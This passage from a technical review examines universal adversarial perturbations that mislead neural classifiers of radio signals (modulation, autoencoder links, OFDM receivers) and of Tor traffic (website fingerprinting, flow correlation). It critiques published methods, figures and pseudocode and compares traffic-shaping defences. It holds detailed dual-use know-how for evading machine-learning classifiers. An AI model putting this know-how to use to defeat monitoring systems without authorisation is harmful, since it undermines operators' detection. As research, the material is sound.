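This objective does not reward variety. An average over many perturbations can never exceed the value for the best one, so a generator that returned the best single vector for every trigger would be optimal. The same limit applies to the error rate. Against an operator that does not respond, a generator can therefore beat a given single vector only if that vector was not the best available. The generator's advantage is protection against an operator that does respond, which requires an extra term in the objective.

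### The training loop

Each training step runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of recorded signals and draw one trigger, with each value uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Run the generator on the trigger to get $G(z)$.
3. Shrink $G(z)$ if it exceeds the power cap.
4. Rotate it by a random phase and add it to every signal in the batch.
5. Run the classifier on the perturbed signals and compute the average loss.
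6. Adjust the generator's weights to raise that loss, together with any extra terms. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

The generators are fully connected networks. The one for the modulation classifier passes 256 random numbers through hidden layers of 5,000 and 1,000 neurons and outputs 256 values, 128 in-phase and 128 quadrature. It has about 6.5 million weights. The smallest generator has one hidden layer of 100 neurons and 2,914 weights.

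The published pseudocode conflicts with the rest of the paper in two places that matter for reimplementing the method. Read literally, it rotates the signal and the perturbation together, which would leave the phase between them unchanged, whereas the accompanying text rotates only the perturbation. The pseudocode also adds the extra terms to a quantity to be minimised, whereas one formula adds them to a quantity to be maximised. With the wrong sign, the term meant to keep perturbations apart would pull them together.

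The cap in step 3 is a remapping function, a step that forces the output to obey a hard limit. For a limit $p$ on the squared length, it replaces $G(z)$ with

$$\begin{cases} \sqrt{p}\;\dfrac{G(z)}{\|G(z)\|_2} & \text{if } \|G(z)\|_2^2 > p \\[2ex] G(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $p = 4$ and the generator produces (3, 4). The squared length is 25, which exceeds the limit of 4, so the function divides the vector by its length, 5, and multiplies it by $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The result is (1.2, 1.6), whose squared length is 1.44 + 2.56 = 4. The function would leave (1, 1) unchanged because its squared length is only 2. The limit applies to the whole window, so the generator may still concentrate its power in a few samples.

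The extra term that creates variety is the $\ell_2$ distance between one perturbation and the next, which training tries to increase. Bahramali and colleagues added it because the perturbations otherwise came out so similar that an average over pilots cancelled much of their effect. (A further term, which makes the perturbations resemble natural noise, is optional.)

The choice of distance rather than squared distance matters in this term. With a cap of 4, perturbations at full power have length 2. If a generator chose at random between a vector $v$ and its opposite $-v$, the distance between two outputs would be 0 or 4, with an average of 2. If its outputs were all perpendicular to one another, the distance would always be $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83, so the term favours the second generator. The squared distance averages 8 for both, so it would favour neither. Programmers often use the squared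 form because it is easier to differentiate, but here it could produce a generator with only two perturbations.

The perturbations $v$ and $-v$ would be one perturbation, since a half-turn of phase on the channel changes one into the other. To measure how varied a generator's outputs are, a tester can write a few thousand of them as vectors of 128 complex numbers, stack them in a matrix and compute its singular values. If one singular value is far larger than the rest, the generator produces a single perturbation with different phases, which an operator can learn almost as easily as a fixed one.

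### The effect of random phase

Step 4 rotates every I/Q pair of the perturbation by the same angle $\theta$, drawn anew for each perturbation, to model a perturbing party that cannot synchronise with the transmitter. For example, a quarter-turn takes (1.2, 1.6) to (−1.6, 1.2). Rotation does not change the length of each pair, so the perturbation stays within the cap.

The following calculation is not in Bahramali and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their model if all angles are equally likely. Write $\delta_\perp$ for $\delta$ after a quarter-turn. The perturbation that arrives is then $\delta\cos\theta + \delta_\perp\sin\theta$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at some input, the loss changes to first order by

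$$(g\cdot\delta)\cos\theta + (g\cdot\delta_\perp)\sin\theta$$

Both the cosine and the sine average to zero over a full circle. The first-order effect on the average loss is therefore zero for every input and every perturbation, however the perturbing party computed it. The first contribution that survives is the second-order one. With $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, its average is

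$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(\delta^{T}H\delta + \delta_\perp^{T}H\delta_\perp\big)$$

A generator trained with random phases must therefore find directions in which the loss curves upwards. The mean gradient is the best choice for a synchronised party under a linear loss, but it has no particular advantage here. The effect also shrinks faster as power falls. Cutting the power by 10 dB divides a first-order effect by about 3.2 and a second-order effect by 10, so results at a PSR of −10 dB should not be extrapolated to −20 dB with a rule taken from synchronised tests.

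However, the average loss differs from the error rate, because a label changes only when the input crosses a boundary, and a perturbation can carry it across at some angles and not at others. Suppose the boundary is flat and the perturbation, at its best angle, moves the input twice as far as needed to reach it. The label then changes at a third of all angles. With a single flat boundary, more power cannot raise this share above half, because the perturbation pushes the input away from the boundary at the other half of the angles. The share can exceed half only if boundaries curve around the input or lie on several sides of it, and a classifier with 11 classes may have both.

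Much of the gradient in any one training step is therefore random variation that depends on the angle drawn. A tester can remove the first-order part of this variation by running each batch at both $\theta$ and $\theta + \pi$. Without this or similar averaging, a generator may train poorly and make the classifier look more robust than it is.

### Results without defences

Bahramali and colleagues tested three systems. The first was VT-CNN2, the modulation classifier from the earlier radio experiments, which they tested on signals at an SNR of 10 dB. The second was an autoencoder link, in which one neural network encodes messages as radio signals and another, trained jointly with it, decodes them. Their link sends one of 16 messages (four bits) as seven I/Q samples. The third was a neural receiver for OFDM, the scheme used in Wi-Fi and 4G, which spreads data over many narrow frequency bands,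 here 64. The network receives a block of pilots and a block of data and outputs bits. The perturbation covers both blocks, so it can corrupt the receiver's estimate of the channel as well as the data.

| | Autoencoder link | Modulation classifier | OFDM receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | share of messages decoded wrongly | accuracy | share of wrong bits |
| SNR | 0 to 14 dB | 10 dB | 5 to 25 dB |
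| PSR | −10 and −2 dB | −20 to −10 dB | −20 and −10 dB |
| Generator compared with single vector | more harmful | no significant improvement | slightly more harmful |
| Training time, generator | 53 s | 5 s | 46 s |
| Training time, single vector | 67 s | 20 s | 45 s |

The generator clearly beat the single vector only on the autoencoder link. For modulation classification, the published paper reports no significant improvement, and Bahramali and colleagues' preprint states that the generator had no advantage.

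They attribute the gain on the autoencoder to the training, because a network can be trained with momentum-based optimisers that are less likely to get stuck in poor local solutions. But such optimisers can also train a single vector. They ported Sadeghi and Larsson's code for the comparison, so the two methods differed in how they searched as well as in how many perturbations they produced. A fairer test would train one vector with the same optimiser, cap and random phases. It is simpler still to draw a thousand perturbations from the trained generator and keep the most harmful one, which does at least as well as the average of the thousand on the same test inputs. That single perturbation is enough for a tester who expects no response from the operator.

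Some of the perturbations were strong. At a PSR of −2 dB, the perturbation has 63% of the signal's power, and at an SNR of 14 dB it is about 16 times as strong as the noise. The paper does not compare it with random noise of equal power, but its curve for the unperturbed autoencoder can serve as a baseline. Extra Gaussian noise at a PSR of −2 dB would lower an SNR of 14 dB to 1.7 dB, and at −10 dB it would lower it to 8.5 dB. The unperturbed error rate at those points is what mere noise would cause, and only errors beyond it count in favour of the design. (The preprint labels the same axis as energy per bit over noise, which would move these readings by roughly 2 dB.)

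### Surrogates and speed

To test attacks made without knowledge of the target network, Bahramali and colleagues trained each generator on a surrogate of a different type from the target. They used a fully connected surrogate with four hidden layers for the convolutional modulation classifier, and convolutional surrogates for the fully connected autoencoder and OFDM receiver. The resulting perturbations were slightly less harmful than those computed on the target networks but still effective on all three systems.

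This supports the idea that the perturbing party need not know the architecture, though only one surrogate was tested per system. The party may still need good data, since the surrogates were trained on the same distribution as the targets. The autoencoder result is the most surprising, because an encoder learns its own set of signals during training and a separately trained surrogate would normally use a different set. Either the two sets are more alike than expected, or much of the harm at PSRs of −6 and −2 dB comes from power alone. A comparison with equal-power noise would help to separate these explanations.

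Training a generator for one PSR takes under a minute. The comparison of training times does not show that generators are generally quicker to train than single vectors. The single vector for the modulation classifier took 20 seconds here, but Sadeghi and Larsson reported 0.3 seconds for their principal-component method on 50 inputs. Once trained, the generator produces a perturbation for that classifier in 0.23 microseconds, presumably averaged over a large batch, which is much shorter than the roughly 128 microseconds of a window in the radio data set. The perturbing party could also generate perturbations beforehand, since a million of them, with 256 four-byte values each, fit in about a gigabyte.

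### Other generator networks

Two groups had trained networks to perturb radio signals before 2021, but for a different situation. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) considered how a transmitter can hide its modulation scheme from an eavesdropper while its intended receiver can still decode the signal. Flowers's thesis, *Adversarial RFML*, had found that ordinary gradient-based perturbations soon made the signal unintelligible. The group's Adversarial Residual Network therefore learns a correction to the transmitter's own signal. In a later version, described in *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks* (2020), training balances losses for evasion at the eavesdropper, communication at the receiver and power at the transmitter. The transmitter has access to the signal before sending it, so the perturbation can depend on the input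 and is not universal.

The other group, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, studied both situations in *Hacking the Waveform* (2020). Their network FIRNet passes a sender's own samples through learned filters so that a classifier mistakes the sender for another device. It trains using only the classifier's output, not its weights, but it too works on a known input. Their jamming waveform comes closer to a universal perturbation because it is a single waveform, optimised over a series of recorded signals and repeated without precise alignment.

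This waveform seems to be independent of the input, although Bahramali and colleagues deny this because its computation uses a set of consecutive inputs. Every universal method computes its perturbation from sample inputs, and Restuccia and colleagues tested the waveform on data kept separate from those samples. With no fading on the jammer's channel, the waveform cut the accuracy of a classifier for 24 modulation schemes from 60% to about 20%. With fading at a high SNR, it halved the accuracy. Restuccia and colleagues limited the waveform's amplitude and did not report a PSR, so these figures cannot be compared with those for the generator.

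In 2025 and 2026, generators driven by random triggers appeared mainly in work on communication links that use neural networks throughout. *ROME* (2025) uses one against semantic communication, in which neural networks transmit the features that carry a message's meaning instead of its exact bits. One version of its generator receives the power limit as an input, so it can account for the final scaling step. A single generator of this kind could cover a range of powers, so a tester would not have to train one for each PSR. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) describes Bahramali and colleagues' generator as particularly suitable when the party adding the perturbation does not know the transmitted content.

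*GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (2025) adapts AdvGAN, an image method, to the autoencoder link. AdvGAN's generator receives the input to be perturbed, but this version uses a short random vector instead. *Intelligent Disruption* (2026), also on autoencoders, adds a second input that describes current conditions, so that the perturbation can follow changes in the perturbing party's channel. The perturbation still does not depend on the message, but generating it requires up-to-date knowledge of the channel, which a tester should list among the assumptions.

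None of these four studies covers modulation classification, where the generator had shown no advantage over a single vector when no defence was used. Recent work on other radio tasks, such as *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* and *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, still uses single vectors.

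A learned perturbation is not necessarily universal, even if it needs no optimisation when used. *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay* (2026) trains a network that perturbs signals as a relay forwards them. Like a generator, the network needs only one forward pass, and it reduced the accuracy of the recovered meaning by up to 89% relative to the unperturbed case. But the relay has the signal it perturbs, so this result is little evidence of what a jammer without the signal could achieve.

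Training a generator may also fail against newer receivers even if they are not robust. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) examines 5G receivers in which a neural network feeds a conventional error-correcting decoder, written out as ten steps so that gradients can pass through it. Those gradients are a poor guide, and standard methods from image recognition find only weak perturbations. Two loss functions designed for the problem raised the rate of undecodable blocks by up to four orders of magnitude over the standard method. A generator learns from the same kind of gradient, so its failure against such a receiver would be weak evidence of robustness until a tester had tried other losses.

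## Perturbing live network traffic without breaking it

A radio perturbation is added to the signal, so its only hard limit is a power cap. A relay that perturbs network traffic can delay a packet, enlarge it or send a dummy packet ahead of it, but it cannot forward a packet that has not arrived. If it drops one, the sender has to retransmit the data. *Defeating DNN-Based Traffic Analysis Systems in Real-Time With Blind Adversarial Perturbations* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2021) builds these limits into the training of a perturbation generator. Its figures take precedence here over those in its 2020 preprint because several timing results changed between the two versions.

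Their generator solves the problem

$$\max_{G} \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} l\big(f(M(x, G(z))),\, f(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a recorded trace and $f$ the classifier. The only change from the radio objective is that a remapping function $M$ replaces the sum $x + G(z)$. Here it turns the generator's output into a change that a relay could make. There are separate remapping functions for delays, sizes and inserted packets.

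The generator has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and as many outputs as the classifier has inputs. For a classifier that reads 5,000 packets, the generator has about five million weights. Training took five hours on a graphics processor, but it happens in advance and does not slow the connection. The published pseudocode swaps the objectives for targeted and untargeted perturbations, so reimplementations should follow the formulas instead.

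### Delays and sizes

The remapping function for timing works on the gaps between packets. It has two limits, $\mu$ for the average change to a gap and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the changes. If the generator's output has mean $\bar{g}$ and standard deviation $s$, the new gaps are

$$x + \frac{G(z) - \max(\bar{g} - \mu, 0) - \min(\bar{g} + \mu, 0)}{s}\,\min(s, \sigma)$$

The numerator shifts the mean into the range from $-\mu$ to $\mu$, and the rest of the formula shrinks the output if its standard deviation is too large. Suppose both limits are 20 ms and the generator produces changes with a mean of 30 ms and a standard deviation of 40 ms. The function first subtracts 10 ms, which lowers the mean to 20 ms, and then halves everything. The result has a standard deviation of 20 ms but a mean of only 10 ms, half the limit. Shrinking first would give a mean of 15 ms, which is within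 the limit and needs no shift. The order makes no difference when $\mu$ is zero, as in most of the published experiments.

This function limits the average and the spread but not any single gap. Nasr and colleagues list non-negative gaps among the constraints that traffic must satisfy, yet nothing in the formula stops it from subtracting 20 ms from a gap of 1 ms. (An optional discriminator makes the changes resemble natural jitter.)

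To change packet sizes, the relay appends random bytes to packets. The remapping function adds at most $n$ bytes to any one packet and at most $N$ in total. It starts with the packet that has the largest addition in the generator's output and works down until the total is used up. On Tor, the additions should come in whole cells of 512 bytes. Suppose the generator outputs additions of 700, 100 and 1,500 bytes for three packets, with $n = 1{,}024$ and $N = 1{,}536$. The third packet comes first and gets two cells, or 1,024 bytes. The first packet gets the remaining cell, and the second gets nothing.

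As printed, the size function multiplies and divides by the cell size, so the cell size cancels and the function never rounds to whole cells. It also lacks a lower bound of zero, so if the total has not run out when the function reaches a packet with a negative request, it shrinks that packet, which would destroy data. Both errors are easy to fix, but a tester who copies the printed version would measure perturbations that no relay could apply.

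### Inserting packets

Deep Fingerprinting reads only packet directions, so a relay can change the classifier's input only by adding packets. The generator therefore produces one number per position. The remapping function picks the $n$ positions whose numbers have the largest absolute values and inserts an outgoing packet (+1) where the number is positive and an incoming packet (−1) where it is negative.

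Take a trace of eight packets and $n = 2$, and suppose the two largest values are −0.8 at position 2 and 0.6 at position 5:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After inserting −1 at position 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| After inserting +1 at position 5 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

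The first insertion puts a −1 where there already was one, but it still changes four of the eight values because each later switch between incoming and outgoing packets moves one place later. The second insertion brings the total to five. Two packets fall off the end of the classifier's window, but the user still receives them.

The order of insertion changes the resulting trace. If the function inserts at position 5 first and then at position 2, the trace becomes +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, which is a different input. The pseudocode doesn't specify the order, so a tester has to choose one and use it both in training and on live traffic.

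Ordinary gradients cannot pass through the step that picks the largest values. A small change in the generator's output usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and occasionally it swaps one position for another, which is a jump. Nasr and colleagues substitute their own gradient. They compute how the loss changes with each value of the perturbed sequence, sum this over the batch, and use the result as the gradient for the generator's output at the same position, as if there were no selection step. They treat the size function the same way.

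The generator can also choose the sizes or timings of the inserted packets. It produces a second list with these values, and only the entries at the $n$ selected positions receive a gradient. If the perturbation covers several features, each has its own list of values, and the gradient for the positions is the average over the features.

The substitute gradient works well enough to produce strong perturbations, but it leaves out the shift. For the first insertion in the example, it would register no change at all. The shift can be included at little cost, although Nasr and colleagues do not do so. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the value at position $j$ of the original trace, inserting a packet of direction $v$ at position $i$ changes the loss to first order by

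$$g_i (v - x_i) + \sum_{j > i} g_j (x_{j-1} - x_j)$$

The first term is the direct effect and the sum is the effect of the shift. One pass backwards through the trace gives the sum for every position. These estimates are rough because each value jumps by 2 and a gradient is accurate only for tiny steps, so the tester should confirm the best positions on the classifier itself. If perturbations trained with the substitute gradient fail against a new classifier, this kind of search is worth trying before concluding that the classifier is robust.

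### How many traces the insertions mislead

Nasr and colleagues converted Deep Fingerprinting to another software library, and their copy was 92% accurate on unperturbed traces, against 98.3% in the original study. Their copy of Var-CNN, which here used only packet directions, was 93% accurate. The table gives the share of traces that each classifier labelled wrongly after the insertions:

| Inserted packets | Overhead | Deep Fingerprinting | Deep Fingerprinting, hardest site | Var-CNN |
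|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40% | 24.2% | 0% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 2.04% | 49.6% | 0% | 80.3% |
| 500 | 11.11% | 91.8% | 4.0% | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 25.00% | 95.7% | 29.0% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 66.67% | 97.7% | 94.7% | 99.0% |

Both the preprint and the published version list an overhead of 0.04% for 20 dummy packets, which is ten times too low. The other rows follow the formula $n / (5000 - n)$, since a window of 5,000 packets with $n$ dummies contains $5000 - n$ real ones. For 20 dummy packets, this formula gives 0.40%.

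Even the corrected overheads hold only for traces that fill the window. In the data set that Sirinam and Juarez collected for Deep Fingerprinting, only 8,121 of the 95,000 traces had more than 5,000 packets. For a page that takes 2,000 packets, 500 dummy packets are an overhead of 25%. Some of the positions chosen for dummy packets may also come after the page's last packet. A relay would have to either keep sending after the page has loaded or skip those insertions, and researchers should state which they assume in their tests.

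Without any perturbation, the error rates are 8% for Deep Fingerprinting and 7% for Var-CNN. With 500 packets, the accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting fell from 92% to 8.2%, a loss of about 84 points. The paper also mistakenly describes this as a reduction "by" 91.8%, which is the resulting error rate. Nasr and colleagues also report inconsistent results at low strengths. Their comparison of defences gives the unprotected classifier an accuracy of 60% with 20 packets and 28% with 100, whereas the error rates in the table imply 76% and 50%. The two sets agree at 500 packets, so that result is the safest to rely on.

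Results varied widely between websites. For the hardest site, a 500-packet perturbation trained on that site alone misled Deep Fingerprinting on only 4% of visits, while 20 packets were enough to mislead it on every visit to the easiest. Protecting all of a relay's users would therefore take about 2,000 packets per page. Because an average over 95 sites is a poor guide to the result for any one site, an operator who monitors a handful of sites should test each of them.

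The attack's success depends just as much on which wrong label is targeted. With 1,000 packets, the generator could make Deep Fingerprinting assign every trace to one site, but for the hardest target it succeeded on only 67% of traces. The claim that targeted perturbations can send every input to a chosen class at 25% overhead therefore holds only for some classes.

The insertion results have no random baseline. Each dummy packet shifts everything after it, so 500 of them at random positions would presumably do considerable damage too. It is therefore unknown how much of the 84 points is due to the design.

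### Timing, and several features at once

For flow correlation, random jitter provides such a baseline. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, DeepCorr recognised 88% of true pairs. Adding Laplace-distributed jitter to the gaps between packets, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 ms, lowered this to 78%. The designed perturbation with the same limits lowered it to 68%, so jitter alone accounted for half of the 20-point drop.

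In one of the published experiments, timing changes with a standard deviation of 50 ms reduced the share of recognised pairs from 95% to 55% (96% to 40% in the preprint). At a stricter false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the share fell from 79% to 21%. These figures better reflect actual use, because an observer who compares thousands of connections needs a threshold at least that strict. Changing packet sizes harmed DeepCorr less than changing the timing.

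Website fingerprinting by Var-CNN was even more sensitive. Changes with a standard deviation of 10 ms gave an error rate of 66.2%, and 20 ms gave 96.0%. At 30 ms the error rate was slightly lower, 94.0%. The 20 ms perturbation is also allowed under a 30 ms limit, so the error rate from training at 30 ms was at least two percentage points below the best achievable.

Combining features helps most where each change is weak:

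- With 100 inserted packets and timing changes of 10 ms, Var-CNN mislabelled 83.9% of traces, compared with 80.3% for the packets alone.
- With 500 packets and 20 ms, it mislabelled 97.0%, compared with 96.8%.
- Timing changes alone brought DeepCorr from 95% to 78% of true pairs at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, and adding 20 inserted packets brought it to 59%.

The last comparison starts from 95%, while the test with random jitter starts from 88% at the same false-positive rate. Nasr and colleagues do not explain the difference, so results from the two experiments should not be combined.

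### Delays that would have to be negative

A perturbation that changes the gaps by zero on average looks free, because it lengthens as many gaps as it shortens. But a relay can shorten a gap only if it has held the earlier packet back. If $\delta_j$ is the change to gap $j$ and the relay holds the first packet for a time $B$, packet $k$ leaves with a delay of

$$D_k = B + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta_j$$

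This delay can never be negative, since the packet would otherwise leave before it arrived. The relay therefore needs a buffer $B$ at least as large as the lowest point the running total reaches below zero. The following example has five changes that add up to zero, for packets that arrive 50 ms apart:

| Gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted change (ms) | −30 | +10 | −20 | +25 | +15 |
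| Running total (ms) | −30 | −20 | −40 | −15 | 0 |
| Delay of the packet with a 40 ms buffer (ms) | 10 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Change achieved without a buffer (ms) | 0 | +10 | −10 | +25 | +15 |

The relay can make every change with a 40 ms buffer. Without the buffer, it cannot make the first change and makes only half of the third. The five changes then add 40 ms in total.

The buffer grows with the length of the connection. If the changes are independent and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their running total after $k$ packets has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{k}$. For $\sigma = 20$ ms and 100 packets, this is 200 ms, ten times $\sigma$. About one perturbation in twenty would need a buffer of more than 390 ms.

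Over a whole trace the growth is somewhat slower, because the remapping function makes the changes sum to zero. In a vector of $n$ changes, the running total after $k$ changes has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{k(1 - k/n)}$, which is largest in the middle. This peak is about 0.7 seconds for the 5,000 gaps that Var-CNN reads, with $\sigma$ = 20 ms, and about 0.4 seconds for the 300 packets that DeepCorr reads in each direction, with $\sigma$ = 50 ms. Loading a web page takes several exchanges between browser and server, and the buffer would slow down each of them.

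The timing changes may not be independent. A generator that alternated between +20 and −20 ms, for example, would never need a buffer of more than 20 ms. Since a universal perturbation is fixed before the connection opens, a tester can compute its running total and read off the buffer it needs. Nasr and colleagues do not report the buffer size. The example they plot, with a standard deviation of 30 ms, has changes of up to about 100 ms in both directions, so it certainly needs a buffer. They argue that the perturbations are a matter of milliseconds, far below the timeouts of network protocols, but this argument covers only the changes to single packets, not their sum.

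The problem is larger when the average change is positive. In some of their experiments, the limit $\mu$ is 50 ms. If this is the average change to each gap, as in the formula, the total delay reaches 15 seconds after 300 packets.

A buffer cannot solve every case, because packets must also stay in order. When several packets of a burst arrive within a millisecond, no relay can shorten the gaps between them by 20 ms. A realistic test therefore passes each recorded trace through a queue. If packet $i$ arrives at time $a_i$ and the relay releases the first packet after holding it for the time $B$, each later packet leaves at

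$$u_i = \max\big(a_i,\; u_{i-1},\; u_{i-1} + (a_i - a_{i-1}) + \delta_i\big)$$

and the classifier receives the gaps between the $u_i$. Until someone repeats the timing experiments in this way, their error rates are better read as what the perturbations could do if a relay were able to apply them exactly. The insertion results for Deep Fingerprinting do not depend on timing, so this objection leaves them standing.

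A milder problem with insertions is that the receiving end must recognize the dummy packets and remove them. Nasr and colleagues applied their perturbations with BLANKET, a pluggable transport they wrote for Tor, which is an add-on that transforms the traffic between a user's Tor software and the first relay. At the start of a session, the two ends agree on a set of perturbations and on encryption keys. Each end then knows which packets are dummies and removes them before passing the rest on. An observer cannot tell the dummies from real packets by their encrypted contents.

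The perturbation specifies where to insert dummy packets in the combined sequence of incoming and outgoing packets, as the observer records it. Neither end sees exactly that sequence, because some packets are always in transit. A dummy packet meant for position 812 may therefore end up a few places earlier or later. The shift experiments in radio suggest that this need not ruin a perturbation, but a tester would have to check this for traffic by moving each insertion a few random places.

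### When the classifier is unknown

A relay rarely knows which classifier an observer runs. To test insertions under this condition, Nasr and colleagues computed the perturbations on Deep Fingerprinting and applied them to AWF, an earlier website classifier by Rimmer and colleagues. Among the traces that both classifiers labelled correctly before the perturbation, they divided the number that AWF then got wrong by the number that Deep Fingerprinting got wrong. This ratio was 30.65% with 100 packets, 85.90% with 500 and 96.53% with 1,000.

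These percentages are shares of the traces that misled Deep Fingerprinting, not overall error rates. With 100 packets, the perturbation misled Deep Fingerprinting on only about 45% of the traces it had labelled correctly, so the estimated error rate without access to the classifier is 30.65% of that, or 14%. The estimate rises to about 78% with 500 packets and 92% with 1,000. Someone perturbing traffic without that access therefore gets little from 100 packets, but loses only a modest part of the effect with 500 or more.

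The test conditions were also favourable. Both classifiers are convolutional networks trained on the same recordings, and the relay's surrogate, Deep Fingerprinting, is the stronger of the two, with two convolutional layers in each block where AWF has one. In practice, an observer is more likely to run a newer classifier than the surrogate, the reverse of this test.

The flow-correlation test used AlexNet, an image network adapted to the task, as the surrogate and DeepCorr as the target. At a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 and a standard deviation of 20 ms, the ratio rose from 46.24% with an average change of zero to 76.14% at 20 ms and 88.51% at 50 ms. The higher ratios thus came from perturbations that delay the traffic by many seconds. For size changes, the ratio ranged from 75.32% to 90.24%.

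### Other ways to disguise a trace

The traffic-shaping schemes WTF-PAD and Walkie-Talkie do not use gradients. WTF-PAD detects unusually long gaps in the traffic and fills some of them with bursts of dummy packets. It requires no information about upcoming traffic and does not delay packets. Walkie-Talkie makes the browser and server take turns sending, then pads the bursts of each page until they match those of another page. An observer should then have to guess between the two pages, which limits accuracy to 50%.

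Nasr and colleagues report that WTF-PAD reduces the accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting to 3% and Walkie-Talkie reduces it to 5%, and they conclude that their own method far outperforms both. They cite the Deep Fingerprinting paper for Walkie-Talkie, but in that paper Sirinam and Juarez trained the classifier on padded traffic and measured 90.7% accuracy against WTF-PAD and 49.7% against Walkie-Talkie. Testing the defenses against a classifier trained on clean traffic would explain the low figures, but Nasr and colleagues do not say that they did this.

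The figures don't support the conclusion on either reading. If the classifier had not seen the padding, the comparison is fair but the results are close. Walkie-Talkie leaves 5% accuracy at 31% overhead, while 1,000 designed insertions leave 4.3% at 25%. WTF-PAD leaves 3% accuracy at 64% overhead, while 2,000 insertions leave 2.3% at 67%. Nasr and colleagues prefer to cite 1% accuracy for their method, but that figure comes from a targeted perturbation that gives every trace the same label, which is still right for one site in 95. If Sirinam and Juarez's figures are the correct ones, the comparison is between a classifier trained on the padding and one that was never trained on the perturbation. The method may have an advantage at 11% overhead, where neither Walkie-Talkie nor WTF-PAD was tested.

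WTF-PAD fails against a retrained network because it disrupts only some of the patterns in a trace, and convolutional filters can recognise the intact ones wherever they occur. Its effectiveness depends on the classifier. In the same tests, AWF reached 60.8% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour method reached 16.0%. Rahman (2019) added packet timing to the input of Deep Fingerprinting and reduced its error on WTF-PAD traffic from 9% to 6.5%. A perturbation that only inserts packets should therefore also be tested against a classifier that uses timing.

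Walkie-Talkie is a stronger defense, but the correct site was among the classifier's two best guesses 98.4% of the time. It also works only if two pages imitate each other. When each visit picked its partner at random, the classifier's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 87.2%. Tor would also have to distribute an up-to-date database of page patterns to every user.

Mockingbird uses a neural network but needs the complete trace. It describes a trace as a series of bursts, each a run of packets in one direction, and can only lengthen them. Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2019), in *Mockingbird*, give the procedure as follows:

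1. Draw a random pool of traces from other websites and pick the one closest to the trace to be protected.
2. Lengthen those bursts that bring the trace nearer to this target.
3. Ask a classifier, called the detector, whether it still recognises the original site, and stop when it no longer does so with confidence.
4. If progress stalls, draw a new pool and continue towards a new target.

The detector's output determines only when to stop. The direction of each step comes from the distance to a random target, not the loss gradient, so the results vary more and are harder for an operator to learn.

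The researchers chose this design after a simpler one failed. A standard gradient-based method, adapted from image recognition to traffic, cut Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy from 98% to 3%, but retraining the classifier on traces perturbed in the same way brought its accuracy back up to 97%. An observer can always retrain this way, since Tor's software is public and anyone can generate perturbed traces. Against retrained classifiers, Mockingbird held accuracy to between 38% and 58%, depending on the setting, at a bandwidth overhead of 58%. Mockingbird used AWF as its detector, while the observer used the stronger Deep Fingerprinting or Var-CNN.

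| Scheme | What it must know in advance | Added bandwidth | Accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting | Classifier trained on the changed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 500 insertions | nothing about the trace | 11% | 8.2% | no |
| Mockingbird | the whole trace | 58% | 38–58% | yes |
| WTF-PAD | nothing about the trace | 64% | 90.7% | yes |
| Walkie-Talkie | the burst patterns of both pages | 31% | 49.7% | yes |

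The range for Mockingbird covers several settings. Nasr and colleagues compare the first two rows directly and find their method better at a fifth of the overhead, but the last column shows why that conclusion does not follow. The comparison does establish that a blind perturbation can work on a live connection, which Mockingbird cannot do without recording the visit first.

Dolos, the system presented in *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2021), is also designed to avoid perturbations that can be computed only after the session ends. It computes patches of dummy packets beforehand and injects them while the page loads, so its perturbations are also universal in the sense used here.

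*A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) cites the paper on blind perturbations alongside newer proposals for disguising traces, such as RBP, an obfuscation method aimed at learned classifiers, and a lightweight scheme that pads according to the distance between distributions. Padding chosen to match a distribution can be universal if the scheme fixes the distribution in advance, but not if it has to measure the rest of the trace first.

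## Making perturbations hard to tell from natural noise

An operator who notices a perturbation can correct the input or refuse to classify it. Whoever adds a perturbation therefore has a reason to make it look like receiver noise on a radio channel, or like jitter (random variation in packet delays) on a network. Researchers who call such perturbations "undetectable", "imperceptible" or "covert" may mean that the perturbation is weak, that its values follow the same distribution as noise, or that it leaves no trace in the classifier's behaviour.

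In radio, a perturbation is usually considered hard to notice if its power is low. Sinha and Soysal, in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, require the perturbation to arrive with no more power than the noise (a perturbation-to-noise ratio of 0 dB or less), by analogy with changes to a photograph that a person cannot see. For a transmitter that perturbs its own signal, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, instead require that the intended receiver can filter out the perturbation and decode the message with almost the usual number of bit errors. This standard preserves communication with the receiver, but it does not limit how noticeable the perturbation is to an operator.

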